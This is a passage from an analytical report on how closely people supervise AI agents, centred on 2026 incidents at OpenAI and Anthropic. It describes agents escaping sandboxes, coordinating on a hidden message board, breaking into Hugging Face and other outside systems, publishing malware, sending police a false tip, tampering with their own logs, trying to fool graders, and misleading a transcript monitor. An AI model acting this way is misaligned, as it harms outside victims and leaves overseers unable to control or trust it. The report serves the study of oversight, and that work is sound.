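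A run starts with a written task and ends when the agent submits an answer, uses up its budget or runs out of time. Nobody needs to reply in between. Anthropic has examined four incidents involving seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human turns. One run contained 1,881 actions.

Most actions in research runs aren't consequential, because a failed experiment in a sandbox wastes little more than computing time. Companies expect no consequential actions in a sealed test, so they have no reason to assign anyone to approve actions there.

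Before a run, people can check that the sandbox is sealed, that the task is solvable and that the prompt specifies what is off limits. During the run they can respond to alerts, and afterwards they can read the transcript of the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

Hacking tests often run without the product's usual safeguards, because a company can't measure how well a model hacks while a classifier blocks its attempts. OpenAI's agents also ran without the automated reviewer that checks requests in Codex. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in these tests because it would flag too much. When neither a person nor a model reviews actions, safety depends entirely on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

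Agents that control laboratory equipment seem to get closer human direction, judging by the low autonomy score of the chemical-handling cluster in Anthropic's study of tool calls. That score doesn't measure how often a person checked a step before the equipment moved, so it can't be used to calculate the number of actions per review.

### Why people open few transcripts

The main result of an evaluation is a score, such as the share of tasks solved. Software calculates the score, and a researcher can use it without reading any transcripts. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had concentrated them on internal coding rather than research runs.

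People cannot read everything the agents write. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the OpenAI incident, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is about three quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and 65 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length.

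Reading a sample of runs does little to catch rare events. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July 2026, it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. If staff had read a random 1% of those runs (about 1,400 transcripts), they would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

Automated checks can narrow the search for problems, but someone has to act on the results. Anthropic also screens its training environments (the tasks with their software and scoring) for flaws that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

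### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than two months after the first known attempt by one of them to get around its restrictions. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to set what the agents did beside what people did:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During a training task, one agent tried and failed to get internet access it was not meant to have | No response reported |
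| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service | No response reported |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through that service | An internal team noticed the notes and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
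| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out | After another alert, staff found the compromise, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
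| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | After an alert, staff began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link and told Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in. Staff who investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, correctly identified the source. They may have found the explanation reassuring, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how important the message board was, although another team had noticed agents' notes in May.

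The July shutdown stopped the agents only briefly. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July with the known weaknesses fixed, and agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours later. The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. No alert at OpenAI led staff to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and Hugging Face's own staff ended it.

The final alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin shutting down the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, created an administrator account and took control of part of the test meant to evaluate them.

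In Axios' account of the June decision, the episode looks like a lapse of supervision in which nobody tried to stop the agents. The July events bring it closer to a loss of control, because staff intervened on 5 July and their correction failed within days of the restart. But OpenAI chose to restart the evaluations and could still end them on 19 July, so the case seems to fall between a deviation and a bounded loss of control on Apollo Research's scale.

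### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

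The agents supervised one another to some extent. One agent took on a coordinating role and sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

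METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions to their tests, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out the flag they were supposed to capture, but wrongly believed that the software would check how they had got it.

That belief led some agents to tamper with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples it found were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two mean different logs. Either way, auditors can no longer assume that an agent hasn't altered its logs.

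METR's investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR expects that other errors remain and can't rule out that the model deliberately misled it.

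The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. It excluded the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. The timeline above therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all hacking evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

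| Model | What it did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python code. 15 outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | PyPI's automatic checks removed the software within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Nothing reported. None of the runs stopped because the company was real |
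| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after its intended target became unreachable | Nothing reported. The model tried eight times to abort the task but could not |

Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of these break-ins, because nobody there knew about them until July or August. The Opus 4.6 case is the most frustrating as a supervision failure, because an agent that stops to ask for help is a useful safeguard only if a person, or at least some software, responds. A working way to abandon the task might have ended that run before it harmed anyone.

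After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. Software first checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then read. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to read them.

The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is encouraging, although Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Because the search started with signs of internet access, it could have missed harm inside the company's own network. Claude could also have overlooked the same problems as the models whose work it was reading.

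The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. During the Institute's own testing, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A false tip to the police

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic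 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Submitting the form was a consequential action, like sending any message to a stranger. Nobody was asked to approve it, though a reviewer would probably have seen the problem, since the text was short and in plain English. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The report also covered cases in which Claude exploited software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting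 them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These cases came to light after the search of 481 million transcripts, which shows that even a very large search can leave milder cases undiscovered or unreported. They don't contradict the search's result, which concerned only incidents as severe as the first four.

### How long detection took

Some of the published dates are only months, so the detection delays for those cases are ranges:

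| Case | Action | Discovery by the company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first attempt to get around restrictions | 8 May | About 26 May, when a team noticed similar behaviour | 18 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
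| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The delay for the Hugging Face break-in is eight days if the 19 July alert counts as discovery, but at that point staff did not yet know that their agents had attacked another company. The victims sometimes learned even later. The police heard about the tip 81 days after it arrived. Anthropic's first three incidents affected three companies, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

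These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. Discovery also depended partly on chance. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have started its review in July, and the April break-ins could have stayed hidden much longer.

PyPI's automated checks removed Claude's malicious software in less than an hour, although they had no information about the evaluation. They examined uploaded software, whereas Anthropic reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests.

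### Why actions per review has no exact value

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. No published account describes anyone at OpenAI reviewing any of these actions in time to stop it, so review coverage was zero as far as outsiders can tell.

A looser count could treat each occasion on which OpenAI's staff looked into the agents' behaviour as a review. Four such occasions are known: 26 May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Dividing 17,600 by four gives 4,400, but the true ratio could be much higher or lower:

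- Some of the 17,600 actions only read public information or failed, so they weren't consequential.
- The count leaves out the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the agents' use of stolen or exposed credentials on other platforms.
- OpenAI doesn't give the total number of times that staff looked at the runs, and there may have been routine checks that found nothing.
- All four occasions fell outside the two and a half days of the count, so none of them could have stopped an action in it.

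Anthropic's runs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If 1% to 10% of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run were consequential, there were about 19 to 188 of them. No human reviewed any of them during the run, so the ratio of consequential actions to human reviews is undefined whichever figure is used.

The actions against Hugging Face came about once every 12 seconds on average, so speed was not the obstacle to supervision that it is in stock trading. A few people working in shifts could have glanced at each action. The difficulty was knowing which agents to watch, since the 700 involved were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

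### How the companies explain what happened

OpenAI blames the behaviour on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. When a task's intended tools were missing or broken, agents sometimes earned a good score by probing the surrounding systems for another way to finish it.

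In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and so mistook real systems for simulated ones. In September, after a closer look at the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. During the PyPI run, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. When Anthropic showed each piece of the same evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of the pieces to be real.

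Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between, and never without the message. A timely human message could therefore have made a large difference, but a single instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end.

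Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. It released a version trained without those tasks, partly because staff found that version more usable, but is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all work in which they have tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

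The new rule about pausing may matter more than the speed of the alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though the company made the estimate knowing what to look for, and an alert two weeks before the break-in had not been enough to prevent it. Had the new rule been in force on 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to show that the activity was harmless before letting it continue.

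Anthropic built a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time. If an agent tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents. It asked outside testers to confirm, before each evaluation, that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable. It also asked them to state in the prompt what is off limits. In October, after the police tip, it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

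Most of these changes add software and involve a person only at the last step. They could greatly shorten detection delays while leaving the share of actions that a person reviews close to zero. They also depend on monitors that an agent's reasoning can't mislead. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The new blocking classifier caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it after learning of the incidents.

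### Whether these tests resemble ordinary use

Both companies argue that the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday work. The agents had been told to hack something, ran without product safeguards and often had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions can reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Anthropic calculates that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

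This is a good argument against assuming that incidents in ordinary office use would be as severe, but a weaker one for thinking that the underlying behaviour occurs only in hacking tests. The OpenAI agent that first tried to get around its restrictions on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet whose linked files it couldn't open. The agents that started leaving notes were trying to get a missing protein database file. The false police tip came from a test of everyday web tasks, in which nobody had asked for an attack.

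In simulations that support the same conclusion, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models seem to do much better, but these were simulations, and some models may have recognised that.

Everyday research inside the companies has more protection than the tests had. Auto mode is the default in Anthropic's coding tool, and the company runs its most autonomous internal agents in either auto mode or a sandbox. Software also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge. Problems that the monitors detect seem to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of working around restrictions at less than 0.01% of responses.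 But a rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 cases to examine in every ten million responses.

Ordinary internal use differs from the July tests mainly because a model checks the agent's riskier steps. In both, a person sees very few of those steps before they happen. In OpenAI's sample of everyday Codex use, only three of 10,000 actions reached a person. Automated reviewers also make mistakes, especially when a request is vague.

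## Comparing the settings on one scale

No single exact measure fits all five settings, because people review different things in each and companies publish different numbers. The table below gives the best available figure for each setting and marks the quality of the evidence behind it. M means someone measured it, sometimes in only one company or incident. D means it follows by arithmetic from published numbers and a stated assumption. J means it is a judgement based on rules, product documentation and known cases.

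| Setting | Actions per review | Review coverage | Catch rate | Hard limits | Can people undo the action? | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (commands with outside effects) | Tens (D) | About 4% (D) | 13.6% (M) | Sandbox, with gaps (J) | Code yes, leaked secrets no (J) | None in most reported cases (M) |
| Infrastructure | 1 with approvals on, undefined with them off (D) | 100% or 0%, average not known (D) | Not known | Bans on some commands in some products (J) | Restarts yes, deletions only if a backup survives (J) | Minutes to a day (J) |
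| Trading | 100,000 or more (J) | Close to 0% (J) | Not known | Strong at regulated brokers, often weak in cryptocurrency (J) | Only by trading back at a new price (J) | Under an hour at Knight (M) |
| Support and user accounts | Tens for content removals (D), not known for refunds and resets | 6% of TikTok's EU removals (M) | Not known | Caps on refunds, but not on the harm from a password reset (J) | Partly (J) | 44 days for the Instagram takeovers (M) |
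| Research inside AI companies | Thousands on a loose count, otherwise undefined (D) | Close to 0% during runs (J) | Not known | Sandboxes, which failed in the known incidents (M) | Not once the agent reaches outside systems (J) | 9 days to more than 6 months (M) |

The coding row would show much more human supervision if it covered only finished code, since people looked at about 86% of the agent-written changes that public projects merged. The trading row leaves out shopping agents whose users approve each basket. The support row relies on content removals because companies don't publish comparable counts for refunds or password resets.

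### How the order changes with the definition

| Counting rule | Order, least supervised first |
|---|---|
| Every consequential action, human reviews only | Trading, research, then the other three |
| Only actions outside a working hard limit, human reviews only | Research, infrastructure without approvals, account changes, coding, trading within limits |
| Every consequential action, with automated reviewers counted | Trading, research, support and infrastructure, coding |

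Trading has the most raw actions per review, by a factor of at least ten. Much of that lead comes from how small each action is. A program that splits one share order into 1,000 small ones looks 1,000 times less supervised than one that places the whole order at once, although the same money is at risk. Infrastructure agents rank near the bottom for the opposite reason. They may run only a few consequential commands an hour, so one person reading a daily report reviews a few dozen, even if the report arrives too late to stop them.

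The ranking changes if we exclude actions whose total harm a hard limit already caps. For a regulated broker with a working loss limit, this excludes most orders. The remaining actions are mainly new software and changes to the limits, which people have time to examine. A cryptocurrency agent's actions still count if it has no such limit, and it belongs near the top of the ranking.

Research moves up because nothing else limited the agents once they were out of their sandboxes. Infrastructure moves up because an agent with permission to delete a database can do all the damage in one permitted command. In support, refunds under a daily cap drop out, but changes to passwords and email addresses remain.

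Counting automated reviewers as supervision changes coding's place on the scale the most. In OpenAI's sample, a model reviewed every request to leave the sandbox, so coverage of those actions rises from about 4% to 100% and the number of actions per review falls to about 1. Trading's place hardly changes, because the checks on its orders are fixed rules that already count as hard limits. TikTok's removals also stay where they are if only the software that makes the decision checks it. The research agents in the summer's incidents had no automated reviewer, but they would look better supervised now that Anthropic has added its blocking classifier.

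The settings differ less once we account for how often reviewers catch the harmful commands they see. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's coding experiment, most harmful commands would get through whether people reviewed 4% of them or all of them.

### Which definition fits the question

The middle rule fits best, provided that a limit counts only after someone has tested it. Let U be the number of consequential actions whose harm isn't capped by a tested limit, and P the number of those that a person reviews in time to stop or undo them. The settings can then be compared by P/U, which is review coverage excluding the capped actions.

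Suppose a support desk's agent issues 2,000 refunds a day under a tested daily cap and changes 50 customers' email addresses. If staff check 100 refunds and no address changes, ordinary review coverage is 100/2,050, or 4.9%. P/U counts only the address changes here, so it is 0/50, or zero, and better describes the customers' exposure to account theft.

Leaving out actions capped by a hard limit keeps the ranking from putting a broker with tested limits above an unwatched agent with database passwords, which would direct attention to the wrong place. But a hard limit isn't supervision, so the resulting figure partly measures the remaining danger instead of human attention. A company should therefore publish figures both with and without capped actions. The rule's main weakness is that a limit may protect only the company that set it.

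Automated reviewers belong in a separate column, because the question concerns human supervision.

By this rule, research inside AI companies was the least supervised setting in the summer of 2026. Coverage alone doesn't clearly separate it from infrastructure agents without approvals or Meta's account recovery tool, which also had coverage at or near zero. Research ranks first because long research runs normally had no human turns, while companies can choose to require approvals for infrastructure, and many do. The evidence for this comes from a small number of disclosed incidents, mostly in hacking tests, and both companies have since changed their monitoring. The evidence for ranking infrastructure above account changes is even weaker, consisting of the default settings of one large provider's product and a single well-documented failure at Meta.

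### What companies report about approvals

Surveys of companies offer a partial check. The sharpest change appears in *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?*, a survey by JumpCloud, which sells software for managing accounts and permissions. The share of organisations that let agents take high-risk actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26% in six months. The share that required review beforehand fell from 40% to 25%, and 44% now rely on automated review afterwards.

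Both waves covered IT leaders at US and UK organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. The earlier wave, reported in JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), had 261 respondents. The later wave had 800, all from organisations that use Google Workspace as their main office software. JumpCloud calls the trend only "directional" because the wording, answer options and sample all changed.

A rise of 15 points is too large to be chance with samples of this size. It also can't come only from more companies giving agents important work. In the earlier wave, 24% of organisations with agents in business-critical work allowed full autonomy. At that rate, even if every organisation in the later wave had agents in business-critical work, the overall figure would have been 24%, but it was 26%.

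The new wording and the Google Workspace requirement are harder to rule out. The earlier report's figures vary a good deal with the question. It puts "human-in-the-loop approvals" at 52% in the US and 64% in the UK, which can't average out to the 40% that required review before high-risk actions. JumpCloud's descriptions of high-risk actions also vary. The earlier report gives payments, identity changes and grants of access as examples. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a post on JumpCloud's site, describes them as actions inside critical databases, live systems and communication platforms, which could include posting a chat message.

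Other evidence on the trend conflicts. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, though one minor action would be enough for a respondent to say yes. Anthropic's usage records also show its own staff intervening less, with the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session falling from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

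Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a move in the opposite direction. VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were working towards doing so. The share answering yes to either fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The August survey had 140 respondents, and each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members. The share also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of seniority doesn't explain the drop. But few companies could have rebuilt their release process in a month, so the drop may reflect changed plans or different respondents more than changed practice.

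The survey results are closer together on the current level. In VentureBeat's August survey, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk agents or changes. Zorz reports that roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking. JumpCloud's 26% is close to both. A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is a quarter to a third, though the three questions differed and willingness isn't the same as practice.

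Surveys that ask narrower questions report lower figures. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the vendor Token Security, found that 13% of organisations ran agents fully autonomously, while 53% kept human review for higher-risk actions. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* surveyed 1,540 security staff in 14 countries in late 2025, and 14% let AI fix security problems with no human involved, according to an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site.

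*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million about five types of AI. Depending on the type, 54% to 59% said their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval. The five types include predictive models and simple process automation, which may never take a consequential action.

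### What the surveys imply for the order

Companies appear more willing to let agents talk to customers than to let them spend money. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders in which 60% used agents for customer-facing tasks, but only 21% let them start financial transactions and 19% let them sign contracts. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limit agents to looking things up. Many support agents may therefore have little authority to misuse, and Meta's recovery tool may be an exception.

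Survey results suggest that practice in technical work is divided. In a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention, and 60% said their agents could not make unapproved system changes (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). One intervention in a long task can still leave most commands unreviewed. None of these surveys isolates stock trading or research inside AI companies, so they can't test the top of either ranking.

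More worryingly, JumpCloud's earlier wave found that prior human approval of high-risk actions was less common where agents did more important work. It was in place at 48% of organisations still testing agents, but only 29% of those using them in business-critical work. Better controls may explain part of this. In the EY survey, organisations with monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54%, against 33% of the rest). They were also more likely to have stopped every incorrect action from taking effect. But only 6% of organisations had such controls, and the survey doesn't show that the controls caused the better results.

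Senior respondents may also overestimate how much control they have, so surveys of executives probably understate how much agents do without supervision. In JumpCloud's earlier wave, 68% of chief information officers believed their agents were fully covered by formal access policies, compared with 35% of IT managers and team leads. Zorz found a gap between answers to general and specific questions. 84% of security leaders claimed to know how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

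### The records that would settle the order

Logs that link each irreversible action to whether a person saw it first would answer most of the open questions. For each action, a company would need to record:

- what the action changed, and the worst harm it could plausibly have done;
- which hard limit applied, and when someone last tested it;
- who saw the action beforehand, what the screen showed and for how long;
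- when the action ran, and when a responsible person learned of any harm.

A sample of about 400 irreversible actions from a setting would be enough to estimate P/U to within roughly five percentage points, if the actions were independent and no tested limit capped their harm. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's study, finding 400 would mean examining about 50,000 calls. A real study would need a larger sample, because actions from the same company tend to resemble one another. Researchers would then plant errors to measure the missing catch rates.

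Joining the records is harder. A model provider sees the tool call, but the approval may be recorded in a customer's payment or ticketing system. Cloud providers can match the two more easily because their own operations agents both request approval and carry out the change. Microsoft could publish the share of its agent's changes that ran in each mode. If customers turned out to approve nearly every destructive change, infrastructure would drop below account changes in the ranking.

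AI companies could do the same for research by reporting how many actions reached systems outside a test and how many of those a person saw beforehand. Regulators can already track some of this without company logs. Stein uses payment tools to show how governments could use public data on tools to track what agents can do. That would help estimate how fast U is growing, but companies would still have to supply P.

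## Estimating where serious incidents are likeliest

The number of serious incidents in a setting depends on how closely humans supervise agents, how many consequential actions the agents take, how often those actions are harmful, and how much damage a single harmful action can do. Thin supervision alone therefore does not make a setting dangerous.

### A formula for harmful actions

Let N be the number of consequential actions in a period and p the chance that one of them is harmful. As before, s is review coverage and d is the catch rate. The expected number of harmful actions that no human review stops is

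N × p × (1 − s·d).

Multiplying this by the average loss per harmful action gives the expected loss. Two hypothetical agents show how much the size of the loss matters. Nobody reviews the first agent's payments, but software caps its total losses at $1,000. A person must approve every action the second agent takes on a company's databases, with the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, and nothing caps the loss.

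| | Payment agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that one is harmful (p) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of harmful actions that people stop (s·d) | 0 | 13.6% |
| Expected harmful actions | 1 | 0.86 |
| Loss from a harmful action | At most $1,000 | $2 million (assumed) |
| Expected loss | At most $1,000 | About $1.7 million |

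The two agents do harm about equally often, but the expected loss from the database agent is at least 1,700 times larger. Removing its approvals would raise the expected number of harmful actions only from 0.86 to 1. A working $1,000 cap would eliminate nearly all of the expected loss, although the damage from a deleted database is harder to cap in software than a payment is.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss similarly, by multiplying the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. Their second term corresponds to 1 − s·d but also covers kill switches, manual overrides and fast detection, so it fits trading better.

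They illustrate the method with Knight Capital's trading accident. They treat the actual loss, which they put at $440 million, as the expected loss, and infer that the faulty installation had a 98% chance of failing. One accident can't support that estimate, since an unlucky firm with a 1% risk would have lost the same amount. Their comparison of remedies also relies on assumed inputs, under which closer oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing of new software would have cut it to $45 million.

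### Why less review need not mean more incidents

The least supervised settings don't necessarily have the most incidents, because the settings also differ in other ways.

People tend to withdraw review where they expect little harm. Meta, for instance, lets code merge without human review only after filters have set aside the riskier changes. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 risky actions, of which one in 100 is harmful, and 99,000 routine actions, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Staff review all the risky actions and no routine ones. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, they miss about 8.6, while the unreviewed actions include about one harmful one. Comparing these totals without accounting for the difference in risk would suggest that review causes harm. The formula therefore has to be applied to each group separately, because a company-wide average for p hides that difference.

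Srivastava and Sah's method assumes that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation, but they give two reasons it might. Companies may test highly automated systems harder, which would make automation look safer than it is. Automated systems may also handle more decisions and so run into more unusual cases, which would make automation look more dangerous than it is. Attackers prefer targets that nobody is watching, which is another reason to expect a link.

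Review may also catch too few harmful actions to matter much. If reviewers catch 13.6% of them, going from full review to none increases the number that get through by only 16%. If reviewers catch 90%, the number increases tenfold. The agents' error rate, p, can easily differ by a factor of a hundred between two kinds of work. Unless reviewers are good, the difference between settings will therefore depend far more on how often agents err than on how often people check.

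Faults can also be correlated. If all of the payment agent's actions depend on one template with a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and a faulty template makes 1,000 of the million payments harmful, the expected number of harmful payments is still one. But on average, 999 periods out of 1,000 have no harmful payments and the other has 1,000. A cap of $1,000 on each payment would allow a loss of $1 million in that period, whereas a cap on the total would still limit the loss.

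Repetition does make a fault easier to find. If staff check a random one in 20 of those payments, they will see about 50 harmful ones, and at a 13.6% catch rate they would almost certainly stop at least one. This assumes that reviewers have an independent chance of catching each harmful payment. Meta's account takeovers suggest that this assumption may not hold, since each request looked like one from a locked-out customer.

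Finally, a clean record is weak evidence that a setting is safe if its worst case is very large, because one rare event can outweigh all other losses. A setting with a 1% chance each year of a $500 million loss has an expected loss of $5 million a year, but there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no such event.

### What incident databases can show

If thin supervision led to many incidents, AI incident databases should contain a disproportionate number from unsupervised agents, and at first sight they do. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and labelled each by how independently the system had acted. In 336 of them, a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Among these, actual harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve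 actions and 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous.

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of autonomy. The registry mixes real events with weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, and the latter almost never involve a victim. The mix differs greatly between the groups:

| How the agent was acting | Records | Found or demonstrated by researchers | Attacks and failures in the field | Field events with actual harm |
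|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an assistant | 83 | 76 | 7 | 6 |
| With human approval | 25 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Semi-autonomously | 169 | 117 | 52 | 40 |
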